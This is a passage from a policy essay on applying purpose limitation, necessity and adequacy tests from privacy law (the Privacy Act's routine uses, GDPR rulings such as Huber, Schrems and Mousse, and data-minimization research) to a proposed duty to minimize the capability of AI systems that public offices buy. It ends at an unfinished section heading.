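Suppose the benefits office kept the letters it received so that it could answer them, and now wants to reread a sample to check whether clerks' replies were accurate. This use is probably compatible with the original purpose, because the two are closely linked, claimants would hardly be surprised, and the likely result is better replies. The office then proposes to search the same letters for signs of fraud and suspend payments. This is also somewhat linked to the original purpose, since both are part of running the benefits scheme. But someone who mentioned an illness while asking about a late payment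 would not expect the search, the data concern health, and the person could lose money needed for rent. Without a law authorizing the search, the office would have a hard time defending it.

Two careful officials could disagree about a third proposal, to train a drafting model on the letters, because the factors have no weights.

The Working Party states that a controller cannot legitimize an incompatible use by writing a new privacy policy. An equivalent rule for AI would stop the benefits office from buying an agent to draft letters and later redefining the task to make the agent look necessary.

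Legislators want a standard that allows necessary new uses of personal data and blocks the rest. Robert Gellman, a privacy consultant who worked on American privacy law as a congressional staff member, calls this "the compatibility problem". In *From the Filing Cabinet to the Cloud*, Gellman (2021) doubts that any wording can do both. He notes that European law at least makes controllers state a purpose against which new uses can be compared, but under the Directive national regulators applied different tests, and in some countries organizations could define purposes very broadly.

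### Fifty years of "routine use"

The United States has run the longest experiment in letting data collectors define their own purposes. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids a federal agency to disclose a person's record without written consent, with several exceptions. One is for any "routine use", which the Act defines as a disclosure compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Despite its name, a routine use need not be routine, and it always sends the record outside the agency.

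Each agency writes its own routine uses. It publishes them in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, waits 30 days for comments, and reports new ones to Congress and to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies. It must consider the comments but needn't answer them. Barnes and Bernstein (2026), in *The "Routine Use" Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974*, defend the arrangement as a "policy escape valve". A payroll contractor needs staff records, for example, and prosecutors need Medicare's records to pursue fraud. No legislature could list every such case in advance. The wording of a published routine use also limits what the agency may do.

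The Act also created the Privacy Protection Study Commission to study how governments and private organizations kept records about people, and whether the Act's rules should apply to more of them. The Commission decided early on that this required an assessment of the Act itself, which it published in 1977 as *The Privacy Act of 1974*. The Commission found that some of the routine uses agencies had published hardly limited anything. The Department of Transportation's routine uses for its records of merchant ship accidents included "use by the general public". The Veterans Administration allowed itself to send information from 16 separate record systems to debt collectors. Some agencies had relabeled as routine uses the disclosures they were already making before the Act. Officials also told the Commission that agencies had begun to trade access to their files, each publishing a routine use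 that allowed disclosure to the other.

A second volume, the Privacy Protection Study Commission's *The Relationship Between Citizen and Government* (1977), traced the weakness to the test, which took account only of the agency's point of view. The Commission wanted to keep the exception and also require disclosures to fit the reasonable expectations under which people had given the information. Congress didn't adopt this requirement, which Gellman thinks would have added one vague idea to another.

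A strict reading of the test also caused trouble. The Social Security Administration decided it could not send benefit data to the Railroad Retirement Board, which needed the data to calculate unemployment payments correctly. The Board estimated that it was overpaying claimants by more than $85,000 a year as a result. The Social Security Administration gave way in June 1977 and published new routine uses. Gellman points out that when an agency read the test too strictly, the disruption forced a solution, but when it wrote a routine use too broadly, nobody with any power had a reason to complain. This difference probably explains more of the later history than bad faith does.

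Project Match, which began the same year, shows how that pressure worked. The Department of Health, Education and Welfare wanted to compare its welfare rolls with the government's list of its own employees, on the theory that anyone on both lists was cheating. The Civil Service Commission's general counsel refused to approve the disclosures because the government had not collected its employees' information to detect welfare fraud. OMB then issued guidance on matching that mostly avoided the question of compatibility, and the Commission reversed its position. Agencies went on to match records widely and cut off some people's benefits because of errors in the data. Congress responded in 1988 with a law that required written agreements and a chance for people to contest the findings. Gellman, the House staff member responsible for the law, says it succeeded politically because it regulated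 procedure and left the legal question about purpose alone.

The exception kept growing. Gellman counts 60 routine uses for the Department of Veterans Affairs' patient records. One lets the department give information to telephone operators who help deaf patients make calls, without limiting it to what the operator needs. The Central Intelligence Agency's list ends with a routine use that applies when no other does. It permits disclosure to "other appropriate recipients" if the agency's lawyers find it lawful and necessary to a lawful government activity. Schwartz (2008) told the Senate in *Protecting Personal Information* that the Defense Department regularly listed more than 20 routine uses in a notice and then linked to 16 "blanket" ones.

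A later academic paper, *Gutting the Privacy Act*, compared notices from two departments working under the same statute. Homeland Security's immigration enforcement agency allowed itself to share records wherever they would help enforce domestic or foreign law. The health department's routine uses were much narrower, though its work also gave it less reason to share records. The notices studied drew few or no comments. So how broadly a purpose was defined depended largely on what each department wanted, and publishing the notices did little to limit it.

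The Act still had some effect. The Commission found a modest fall in disclosures, and the State Department stopped regularly reporting on Americans abroad to the FBI, the CIA and the tax authorities. Having to state their purposes made officials stop some practices they didn't much need.

### The 2026 proposal to abolish it

In early 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, gained access to the Treasury's payment systems, and labor unions sued. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government*, published by Congresswoman Trahan's office in February 2026, reports that the government relied on two exceptions in the Privacy Act. For access inside the Treasury, it cited the exception for employees who need a record to do their jobs. DOGE's assignment was to improve software and computer systems across the government, so almost any record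 could count as needed. For sharing outside the Treasury, the government cited a routine use covering the detection of improper payments, which the Treasury had published in February 2020, before DOGE existed.

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, opposes the administration, and her office's language reflects that. But her report blames administrations of both parties, and the Treasury's notice supports the charge, since it stayed in place throughout the Biden years. The report also describes a weak legal test. A federal appeals court in Washington has treated a disclosure as compatible if it "would not actually frustrate the purposes" for which the agency gathered the information, and very few disclosures would frustrate the purpose of a payment record.

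Trahan's office proposes to take the power to define purposes away from agencies. An agency could process personal data only for a purpose that Congress had authorized by statute or listed as an exception. Each exception would name the kinds of processing it allowed, so permission to disclose data would not imply permission to collect it. Congress would first inventory existing routine uses and keep the worthwhile ones, such as sharing records to respond to a data breach. It would then abolish both the routine use exception and the exception for employees who need a record. Presidents could no longer create purposes by executive order.

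### What the company disclosed or what the customer asked for

American states have tried two ways of limiting what data companies collect. Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act, passed in 2021, limits collection to what is adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary for the purposes the company has disclosed to the consumer. The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024 lets a company collect only the data it reasonably needs, and only in proportion to that need, to supply the particular product or service the consumer asked for. It allows companies to process sensitive data, such as health data, only if this is strictly necessary for that product or service.

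If the developer of a flashlight app discloses that it collects data for targeted advertising, it can argue in Virginia that it needs the phone's location because location helps it choose advertisements. In Maryland, the developer has to explain why the app needs the location to work as a flashlight. Maryland's rule at least partly prevents the company from defining the purpose itself.

But the company still designs the product. It can offer a "flashlight with local deals" and say that the customer asked for both. Maryland's limit based on the customer's request applies to collection, while the test for later uses is again whether they are compatible with the disclosed purposes. The American Privacy Rights Act, a 2024 bill that Congress did not pass, had a similar structure. According to Trahan's office, the bill would by default have let a company use data only for a product or service the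 consumer had expressly requested, but it also listed other permitted purposes, including market research.

Maryland's law has applied only to data processed since April 2026, so there has been little time to enforce it. California offers a better test of the disclosure approach, because its regulations also require a company's purposes to match what consumers reasonably expect. In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced a $1.55 million settlement with Healthline, a health information website. Among other things, the state alleged that Healthline had breached purpose limitation by giving advertisers article titles that suggested a reader had a particular diagnosis. No court ruled on this theory, but the expectations test, which resembles the one the federal commission recommended in 1977, gave the regulator a standard that the company hadn't written.

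### The benefits office under three purposes

AI deployers have the same freedom. The benefits office could describe its task in any of these ways:

| Task the office writes down | System it could justify | Later uses the wording already covers |
|---|---|---|
| Assign each letter to one of six queues | Keyword classifier | None |
| Draft a reply for a clerk to approve, using dates and payments from the case file | Small model with case-file search | Very few |
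| Improve service to claimants | Frontier agent, or anything else | Reminder calls, predicting who will appeal, deciding claims faster |

Under the third description, the office complies with capability minimization whatever system it buys. If an inspector asks why a small model would not be enough, the office can always name an improvement in service that needs a stronger one. It can also extend the agent's work without changing its stated purpose, much as the Treasury could present DOGE's work as an example of detecting improper payments.

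The narrow descriptions also have drawbacks. A frontier agent reading the whole file might notice that a claimant who wrote about a change of address is also entitled to a disability supplement and has never applied for it. An office limited to sorting letters would miss this, and the claimant would lose money every month. The same kind of strictness caused the railroad agency's overpayments.

A reasonable middle course is to require, before the purchase, a task description that somebody could use to recognize failure. A draft reply with the wrong payment date fails under the second description. Failure to "improve service" is hard to define, and failure to "improve productivity" is impossible to define unless the office also says whose work it will measure and how.

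Maryland's approach suggests another way to narrow the task, by defining it as what the person served has asked for. If a claimant asks why her payment fell in March, the office needs a system that can find the reason and explain it, not one that estimates how likely she is to complain. This works for answering letters because each letter contains a request. It doesn't work for detecting fraud, choosing whom to inspect or monitoring staff, because the people affected haven't asked for anything. A legislature would have to ban such uses or list the ones it allows.

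Existing privacy law won't always cover a change of task. Suppose the office asks the agent that drafts its letters to recommend which payments to suspend for missing paperwork. The agent reads the same files, and the office can say the purpose is still administering benefits. Yet the agent has gone from writing letters that a clerk checks to influencing whether somebody can pay the rent. A fairly general description of purpose can help determine which records to collect, but the choice of an AI system depends on details of the work.

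### An assistant for everybody

Some purchases have no single task to describe. Suppose the city buys all its staff access to a chatbot built on a general-purpose model. In one morning, a clerk uses it to shorten a memo, fix a spreadsheet formula and ask what a new housing regulation means. The city can't list the tasks in advance because staff decide on them as they work.

If the duty applies to the license as a whole, the hardest task sets the requirement for all the others. Suppose city staff make 1,000 requests a day and a small model could handle 950 of them. The other 50 justify a frontier model, and the city then uses it for all 1,000. Adding tasks to the license can raise the capability it justifies but never lower it. A city that wanted the strongest model would therefore have a reason to buy one assistant for everyone instead of separate tools for each office.

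The city could instead apply the duty to each request by routing (sending each request to one of several models, usually the cheapest that can handle it). Only the 50 difficult requests would then reach the frontier model. The clerk's request would define the task, and the manager's description would matter less. But the city or its vendor would still have to set the threshold for "difficult". Routing by difficulty also doesn't determine whether staff should use AI for a particular job at all. A clerk's request for help in rejecting a claim might be easy enough for the small model, even if staff shouldn't be using AI for that job.

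Tasks also change after the purchase, as when the vendor adds a tool that sends email or staff discover that the assistant is good at summarizing medical reports. A deployer could use the factors in Article 6(4) to compare the new task with the old one, asking how closely they are linked, what the people affected would expect and what could happen to them. Some event would have to trigger the comparison. A new tool or data source is easy to notice because an administrator usually has to switch it on, but there is no such signal when a clerk starts pasting in medical reports.

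### Could a regulator write the purposes?

If deployers write purposes that suit themselves, a regulator or legislature could write the purposes for them, category by category. Trahan's plan would do this for federal data. For AI, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 already classifies many uses by purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating whether people are eligible for public assistance benefits. Under the Act, an organization that repurposes a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties.

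In the United States, purposes drafted centrally have not always been narrow. In March 2025 an executive order told agencies to add a routine use for sharing records with the Treasury to prevent improper payments, and OMB later supplied the wording. It required that information be "relevant to review payment and award eligibility," a condition that, according to Trahan's office, could cover any record connected with federal payments. Congress, which Trahan's office thinks should make such decisions, has written broad purposes too. In 1976 it required every federal agency to give the Veterans Administration any information the VA's head requested to verify other information. The Privacy Protection Study Commission thought this language so sweeping that it effectively nullified the routine use concept.

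A list written by outsiders improves on routine use because the deployer can no longer invent a purpose after the fact to fit the system it has bought. The argument about breadth also takes place in public, before anybody has a particular product to defend.

For capability minimization, though, the categories are too coarse. "Evaluating eligibility for benefits" could describe a program with twenty fixed rules about income and residence, or a frontier agent that weighs medical evidence. The classification requires the office to take more care, but it doesn't establish which of the two systems is enough. The category's boundary is also hard to draw, because a reply explaining why a claimant doesn't qualify is partly a letter and partly a judgment on eligibility.

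Hundreds of local offices sort and answer similar letters, so a national regulator could define that task once, in detail, including what the system may decide and when a clerk must take over. Offices could no longer broaden the task themselves, and vendors would know what to build for. The regulator would have to revise the definition whenever benefit rules changed, and would need a way to grant exceptions to offices with unusual caseloads. It could not do the same for a general-purpose assistant on every clerk's desk. It could forbid particular uses of that assistant, such as deciding claims, but would have to let each user define the rest of the task.

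## Necessity and how courts have read it

Suppose the benefits office has written down a narrow task: draft replies for a clerk to approve, using dates and payments from the case file. It buys the frontier agent, and an inspector objects that a small model would have been enough. European judges have settled the same kind of dispute about personal data for almost twenty years, so their rulings give some idea of how often an outsider can tell that an organization used more than it needed.

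### Strict and lenient readings

On a strict reading of "necessary", an organization may use only data it could not achieve its purpose without. On a lenient reading, the data only have to be useful and not excessive. A railway that asks for an email address to send a ticket passes on both readings. If it also asks for a phone number in case the email doesn't arrive, it probably passes only on the lenient one.

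The GDPR's phrase "limited to what is necessary" seems closer to the strict reading than the Directive's "not excessive". CIPL denies that the rule changed in substance. It is part of the Hunton law firm, which funds it together with more than 85 member companies.

CIPL's view still has some merit, because the Directive already used the word "necessary" in its list of lawful grounds for processing data, and judges were applying a necessity requirement long before the GDPR. But continuity doesn't make the requirement lenient, since the old rule may already have been strict. In an endnote to its claim of continuity, CIPL quotes a legal commentary that lists cases in which the EU's highest court demanded "strict necessity". CIPL's definition of necessity is also inconsistent. One figure in its paper limits processing to data that are essential, "not merely useful", but also allows additional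 data wherever the benefit outweighs the risk to the people concerned. The second rule is broader than the first, because plenty of data are beneficial without being essential.

The privacy campaign group noyb says the GDPR limits processing to strictly necessary data, even when a user has consented to it (*CJEU*, 2024). The statement was about a case that noyb's founder, Max Schrems, had just won. Like CIPL, noyb has a stake in how the law is read.

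The judges' usual test falls between the two. According to *CJEU Case C-394/23 / Judgment*, a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, processing is unnecessary if the organization could reasonably achieve its objective "just as effectively by other means less restrictive" of people's rights. An organization therefore can't justify processing even useful data if a less intrusive method works equally well. But if that method works slightly worse, the organization can keep the data under a literal reading of the test.

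### Huber: a more effective register

Heinz Huber, an Austrian insurance agent, moved to Germany in 1996. Germany kept a central register of foreign residents, which contained his passport details, his marital status and a record of his entries into and exits from the country. It had no such register for Germans, who appeared only in the roughly 7,700 district registers that covered everybody. In 2000, Huber asked the authorities to delete his data, and they refused. The dispute reached the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which ruled in December 2008.

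Germany used the register for three purposes, and the Court considered each separately. It held that storing named individuals' data could never be necessary for statistics, because anonymous data would be enough. It found that using a register of only foreigners to fight crime was discriminatory, because Germans also commit crimes. The third purpose, applying the rules on the right of residence, was harder to assess. The Court said a central register could be necessary if it helped officials apply those rules more effectively, even if the district registers already contained everything they needed. The central register could contain only the data needed for that task, and the German court had to check whether Germany met both conditions.

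Advocate General Poiares Maduro, an adviser to the Court, had put the standard more strictly. According to the case summary *Huber v Bundesrepublik Deutschland (European Citizenship)*, he said an authority must show that its measure is the least restrictive way to achieve its aim. The headline of the European Court of Justice's press release, *A centralised register of foreign nationals may contain only those data* (2008), also includes the words "strictly necessary".

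The headline and the ruling are compatible, because the Court was strict about which facts the register could contain but lenient about how Germany organized them. Choosing an AI system is more like deciding how to organize the register than deciding what goes in it. The benefits office could admit that a small model can draft replies and still argue, as Germany did for its register, that the frontier agent does the work more effectively.

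### Schrems: data without limit

Meta collects data about Facebook users on Facebook itself and on other companies' websites, through embedded buttons and tracking code. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, Schrems regularly received advertisements aimed at gay people, although he had never indicated his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile. He sued in Austria in 2014. The Austrian Supreme Court later asked whether Meta could use all the data it held for targeted advertising, regardless of how old the data was or what type it was.

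In October 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd* that data minimization forbids a company from using all the data it holds about a person for targeted advertising without limits on the data's age or subject. The court relied partly on an earlier case about a Latvian tax authority, in which it had ruled out generalized and indiscriminate collection, as 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* explains.

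The Court left the Austrian judges to decide how long Meta could keep the data. datenrecht.ch, a Swiss law site, notes that the Court prohibited the practice outright because it was so extensive, though it could have left them the whole balancing exercise. A Schrems lawyer quoted by noyb expects that Meta will be able to use only a small part of its data, some of which could date from 2004. The lawyer may be right, but the ruling contains no figure. Meta can't keep everything forever, but the judgment doesn't settle whether two years would be acceptable.

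### Mousse: one box too many

The French railway's ticket website, SNCF Connect, made every buyer choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". Mousse, a French association, complained to CNIL, which closed the complaint in March 2021. CNIL reasoned that people customarily use titles in civil, commercial and administrative correspondence, so the railway could treat them as necessary. Mousse took the matter to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, which asked the European judges whether custom could make it necessary to collect such data.

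In January 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company relying on its contract with a customer may process only data that are "objectively indispensable" for carrying out the contract properly (*GDPR and rail transport*, 2025). The case concerned the railway SNCF, which asked customers for their gender. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the Court accepted that messages to passengers, for example about changes to their journey, can be part of the contract, but the messages did not need to mention gender. SNCF could greet everyone in neutral terms, which would be workable and less intrusive. SNCF also pointed to its night trains, where some carriages are reserved by gender, but this could not justify asking every customer on every train. Common practice and social convention did not justify it either.

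France's Conseil d'État issued its final decision, *Association Mousse*, on 31 July 2025. The court accepted that many customers probably expect a title, but found that the railway could have satisfied them by making the question optional. Nothing in the file suggested that a ticket without a title made a passenger harder to identify. The court annulled CNIL's decision and sent the complaint back to it for reconsideration. It refused Mousse's request for an order and a fine against the company, which said it would stop collecting titles completely by November 2025.

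Few necessity disputes are easier than this one, which involved one question, two possible answers and an alternative that imposed almost no burden. Even so, two courts rejected the conclusion of France's specialist regulator.

The result also depended on how the European judges described the objective. They asked what the railway needed to carry and inform its passengers. If they had described its purpose as greeting passengers by their customary title, the title would have been indispensable by definition. An AI inspector would need the same freedom to describe the objective, because an office that described its task as "drafting replies of frontier quality" would otherwise always be able to justify using a frontier system.

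### Cases in between

Mousse concerned a single unnecessary field, and Schrems concerned collection without any limit. Most organizations' practices fall between the two, and the rulings on such practices have been less clear.

In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a social network needs to personalize what its users see. Barczentewicz reports in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* that the court required personalization to be more than useful to count as necessary, and doubted that it was, but left the decision to the German court.

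National courts have had to go further in disputes over how Amazon monitors its warehouse staff. The data protection authority of Lower Saxony, Germany, ordered a warehouse to stop its continuous processing of workers' performance data. Global Data Review's *Amazon wins employee data collection appeal against Lower Saxony regulator* (2023) reports that a Hanover court overturned the order in February 2023. The regulator, LfD Niedersachsen, replied in *Urteil zur Beschäftigtendatenerhebung bei Amazon Winsen* (2023) that the workers' personality rights outweigh the company's business interests. Correctiv's *Nach Urteil zur Mitarbeiterkontrolle bei Amazon* reports that the regulator then appealed. So the two sides disagreed about both what Amazon needed and how to weigh the interests.

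In France, CNIL inspected Amazon's warehouses in 2019 and fined the company in December 2023 over data from the handheld scanners that workers use. According to HR Law Canada, CNIL thought that real-time data and a selection of weekly totals should be enough for helping or reassigning staff. Insurance Journal's *French Regulator Fines Amazon for ‘Intrusive’ Staff Surveillance* (2024) reports that Amazon's spokesperson called such systems "industry standard" and necessary for safety, quality and efficiency. After Mousse, the claim that they are industry standard is a weak defence.

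The Council of State decided Amazon's appeal on 23 December 2025. The trade publication PPC Land describes the ruling in *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*. The court accepted three indicators that CNIL had rejected:

- One flags items that a worker scans less than 1.25 seconds apart while putting them away, which may mean a mistake.
- Another records when a scanner has been idle for more than ten minutes in a row.
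- The last measures scanner activity just before and after scheduled breaks.

The thresholds helped Amazon. The court noted that the idle-time indicator excludes pauses shorter than its threshold, and that the scanning indicator doesn't force anybody to work at a given speed. But Amazon lost on retention, because it kept all its quality and productivity indicators for 31 days. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, Amazon had kept them without distinction for a variety of purposes.

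These cases are few, and the Hanover ruling was appealed. Still, courts found CNIL too lenient about how a railway greets its customers and too strict about warehouse scanners, which is hard to explain as bias in either direction. Competent people seem to disagree about what an organization needs once its data are of some use. A company can improve its chances by setting limits and giving a reason for each.

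### Applying the test to models

Under the judges' formula, the question for AI would be whether a less capable system could reasonably have done the job just as effectively. Sometimes the answer is clearly yes. If the office sends every letter containing "appeal" to one queue and every letter containing "new address" to another, a keyword classifier does this perfectly, and a frontier agent can't do it better. The agent's access to case files is then unnecessary, as was the railway's question about titles. An inspector could also show that a drafting agent's unused tool for changing payments is unnecessary by removing it and checking that the drafts stay the same.

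Suppose the office tries two models on 1,000 old letters and gives both the same access to case files. The small model writes 940 acceptable drafts and the frontier model writes 955.

| The office's choice | Strict reading | Equally effective alternative | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier agent for keyword sorting | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Probably excessive |
| Drafting agent with an unused payment tool | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Not useful |
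| Frontier model with 955 good drafts instead of 940 | Unnecessary, if clerks can manage with 940 | Necessary | Necessary |

The readings agree about the keyword sorting and the unused tool but not about the drafting model. On the strict reading, the office can use the small model and have clerks correct the 60 bad drafts. On the judges' formula, the small model is not equally effective, because it produces 15 more bad drafts in every 1,000 letters. A judge might call 15 too few to matter, since the formula includes "reasonably". But an office that answers 100,000 letters a year would have 1,500 more bad drafts to catch, and Huber suggests that greater effectiveness can be enough to establish necessity.

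The legal test, read literally, is therefore weaker than capability minimization. It compares the alternative with the system the office chose, so any real advantage can justify choosing the stronger model. Capability minimization compares both systems with a standard fixed in advance. If that standard is 930 good drafts, both models pass and the office has to take the small one. The dispute is then about who chose 930 and how to measure a good draft, which is a problem of adequacy.

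The words "less intrusive" raise a different problem. Judges can see how an unnecessary question intrudes on a railway passenger, but a frontier model reading a letter doesn't obviously intrude on the claimant more than a small model reading the same letter. CIPL cites a paper by the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein, which argues that processing large datasets can be essential to protect people from biased or inaccurate AI. The office could similarly argue that a frontier model protects claimants by reducing the number of wrong letters. A duty to limit skill would have to specify what harm the additional skill does, because otherwise a judge would have nothing to weigh against the better drafts.

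Delay is also a problem. Huber's case took more than eight years from his request to the ruling, and Schrems's took ten from his lawsuit to the ruling. Amazon's took six years from inspection to final decision. AI models change much faster, so by the time a court ruled on the office's purchase, the office would probably have replaced both models several times.

A court could judge the purchase by the models the office could have bought on the day it signed the contract, rather than by newer products. The Council of State took a similar approach in Mousse, examining the railway's practice as it stood when CNIL closed the complaint. That test would be fair to the office, but it wouldn't settle whether the office has to switch when a smaller model becomes adequate later.

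### Who has to prove it

When the evidence is unclear, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. The GDPR puts that burden on the controller, which decided the dispute over retention in the French Amazon case. According to PPC Land, the court found that Amazon had not established why it needed to keep each indicator for 31 days. CNIL did not have to prove that a week would have been enough.

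If an inspector had to prove that the benefits office bought a more capable model than it needed, few cases would succeed. The inspector would need the office's letters and case files, a smaller model, and enough skill to set it up well. The office could attribute any good result from the smaller model to an unusually easy sample, and it knows its caseload far better than the inspector does.

Putting the whole burden of proof on the office is also unworkable. The office would have to show that no less capable system could do the job, and there are hundreds of models with many possible settings. A failed test is weak evidence that a model can't do the job, because the model might pass with a better prompt. Amazon's task was much easier, since it only had to give reasons for keeping data it already had.

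The judges have mostly avoided this problem by comparing the controller's choice with specific alternatives. In Huber these were anonymous data for the statistics and the existing district registers for the residence rules, and in Mousse they were a neutral greeting or an optional question. A regulator could take the same approach to AI. The office would compare its chosen system with a short list of alternatives, perhaps a keyword classifier and one or two small models, and explain why each was inadequate. If an inspector or a claimants' group then proposed another plausible system, the office would have to test it or give a good reason not to.

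Industry would have trouble calling this unreasonable, because CIPL's own necessity test for data in AI has much the same structure. An organization defines its purpose and a measure of success, then records which less intrusive methods it considered and why they were insufficient. It also checks how using less data affects the results and whether the benefit of more data levels off. Finally, it limits how long it keeps the data and makes someone responsible for reviewing the decision. A benefits office could run the same check on models by plotting the number of good drafts against model size.

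The cost of comparing systems would fall hardest on small deployers. A village council might spend more on the comparison than on the license, while a large company could produce extensive documentation to justify whatever it wanted to buy. Vendors already know a good deal about how their smaller models perform, so a rule could require them to share that information with customers.

The burden of proof should probably also depend on what the office wants to add. If nobody can show that an agent needs access to medical records, leaving them out is a sensible default, and the office can test the effect by removing the access. A default in favor of the less skilled model is harder to defend, because claimants may receive worse letters while the office and the inspector argue. The rule could therefore require the office to justify each addition of tools, data or autonomy from the start. Before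 the office had to justify using a more skilled model, the rule could require the inspector to name a specific smaller one and give some evidence that it can do the work, such as results from another benefits office with similar letters.

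## Adequacy and how it is measured

The benefits office can't explain why a smaller model was inadequate until someone defines "adequate". The GDPR uses the word too, but it contains no measure of adequacy or necessity. Machine learning researchers have tried to supply one, mostly for recommender systems, which predict what people will like from what they liked before. These systems are a hard case for data minimization because a film website can work without knowing a visitor's taste, but its recommendations usually get a little better with each rating it collects.

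### Turning "necessary" into a number

Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, proposed to replace a vague purpose such as "improving user experience" with a performance score. Let k be the number of ratings the system may see from each user, q(k) the quality of a user's recommendations with k ratings, and λ the loss of quality that somebody is willing to accept. They gave two definitions:

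- Global minimization: the smallest k for which q(all) − q(k), averaged over users, is at most λ.
- Per-user minimization: the smallest k for which q(all) − q(k) is at most λ for every single user.

The definitions were tested on about 2,500 people who had rated films on the website MovieLens, and the results were checked on Google reviews of places. The system had all the ratings from 70% of the users and at most 1, 3, 7, 15 or 100 ratings from each of the others. It had to predict ratings it had not been given. One prediction method relied on the 30 most similar users. Another, called SVD, summarized each user and each film in 30 numbers.

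With SVD and seven randomly chosen ratings per user, the system used 90% less data, and its typical error (the root mean square error) rose only from 0.818 to 0.843 stars on a scale from half a star to five. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 61% of all ratings were 3, 3.5 or 4, so even a poor guess was seldom far off. The system could also still learn from the complete histories of the other 70% of users.

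The minimum number of ratings per user depended heavily on λ, the acceptable loss. One rating was enough for a loss of 0.06 stars, but the system needed seven for 0.03 and fifteen for 0.02. The method also mattered. With seven ratings, the loss was 0.098 stars for the similar-users method and 0.025 for SVD. The result also depended on the score used. When Biega and colleagues measured how well SVD ranked a user's top ten films, a single random rating did as well as the full history. A website could therefore justify collecting either one rating or fifteen from the same people by choosing the loss, the method or the score.

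Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, ask instead how much the next rating would add. A system with very little data performs badly. As it collects more, its error falls along a fairly predictable curve, and eventually the curve flattens. They argue that a company would find it hard to call data necessary once the curve is flat. Their procedure finds that point while collection is still going on:

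1. Collect a small batch, which in the main experiments was 2% of the available ratings.
2. Train the model on subsets of different sizes, and measure each version's error on ratings set aside for testing.
3. Fit a curve to the errors. It has three pieces, each of the form E(n) = a × n^(−b), where n is the number of ratings and a and b differ from piece to piece.
4. Calculate the slope at the present n. Stop if one more rating would reduce the error by less than a threshold t, that is, if a × b × n^(−b−1) < t. Otherwise collect another batch.

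On reviews by 1,500 Google users, with t at 2 × 10⁻⁷, the procedure stopped after collecting 41% of the available ratings. The correct stopping point, calculated from all the data, was 42%. The more common approach of fitting one curve to the whole process collected 62%, because the curve projected that the improvement would continue.

The procedure finds the stopping point accurately, but someone still has to choose the threshold, t. On ratings by 5,000 MovieLens users, the correct stopping point was 13% of the data when t was 5 × 10⁻⁷, 23% at 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 53% at 5 × 10⁻⁸. Shanmugam and colleagues suggest asking users what they prefer, or making t so small that users notice no difference. They also warn that a company acting in bad faith could choose a type of model that needs a lot of personal data. The benefits office could similarly justify using a frontier model by testing every system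 with instructions that only a frontier model can follow.

### Who sets the acceptable loss

Adequacy needs no threshold when an option that uses less data works just as well. *From Principle to Practice* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2023) describes a €2.75 million fine over a model for detecting fraud in childcare benefits. The tax agency had collected applicants' citizenship, although knowing whether they were residents would have worked equally well. The French railway's question about titles was similarly unnecessary.

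More often the extra detail helps slightly. In *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models*, Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020) describe a tool they built at IBM that replaces exact values with ranges, such as a ten-year age band instead of an age. It widens the ranges until the model's accuracy falls to a minimum that the user has to set. Goldsteen and colleagues remark that a model's owner typically doesn't want to give up any accuracy. If the owner sets the minimum at the original accuracy, the tool may classify all the data as necessary.

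Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed the field and found no standard way to evaluate minimization and no agreement on how to measure usefulness or privacy. They read "necessary" as the least information that reaches an "acceptable utility threshold". They say that regulations become hard to apply when collecting much more data makes a model only slightly more accurate. Five years after Biega and colleagues introduced λ, researchers could compute the minimum for a given threshold but had no agreed way to set the threshold.

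### One year of letters

The same thing happens with AI systems. Suppose the benefits office receives 100,000 letters a year and wants to sort them into queues. It has tested three systems:

| System | Sorted correctly | Errors a year | Meets 90% | Meets 95% | Meets 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 94% | 6,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Mid-sized model | 97% | 3,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frontier system | 98% | 2,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

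Capability minimization selects the small model if the standard is 90%, the mid-sized model if it is 95%, and the frontier system if it is 97.5%. All three standards are defensible. An office that wants the frontier system can point out that every misfiled letter delays someone's payment, while an office that wants to save money can say that clerks catch most mistakes.

The office could follow Biega and colleagues and accept a certain loss compared with the best system, but it would still have to choose how much. It would select the small model if it accepted a loss of five percentage points, the mid-sized model at two points and the frontier system at half a point. This kind of standard also becomes stricter as the best system improves. If next year's best system sorts 99.5% correctly, the unchanged small model will fail the five-point test.

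The office could instead follow Shanmugam and colleagues and measure the gain from each step up. Moving from the small model to the mid-sized one adds 3,000 correct letters, and moving from there to the frontier system adds another 1,000. If each step must add at least 2,000, the office stops at the mid-sized model. But if the vendor withdraws the mid-sized model, moving from the small model to the frontier system adds 4,000, so the frontier system becomes justified.

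Measurement error also matters when systems are this close. In a test on 1,000 letters, a model whose true accuracy is 97% will usually score between 96% and 98%, so the office can't tell whether it meets a 97.5% standard. A test on 10,000 letters narrows the range to about a third of a percentage point either way. But somebody has to decide the correct queue for each letter, and if two experienced clerks disagree about 3% of them, the difference between 97% and 98% may mean very little.

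The least arbitrary standard of adequacy is probably the office's own record before it bought any AI, because nobody chose that figure to favor a product. If clerks sorted 96% of letters correctly last year, an adequate system would do at least as well. Claimants might reasonably expect a new system to do better, but the office would then have to argue openly for a higher number.

### Per system or per request

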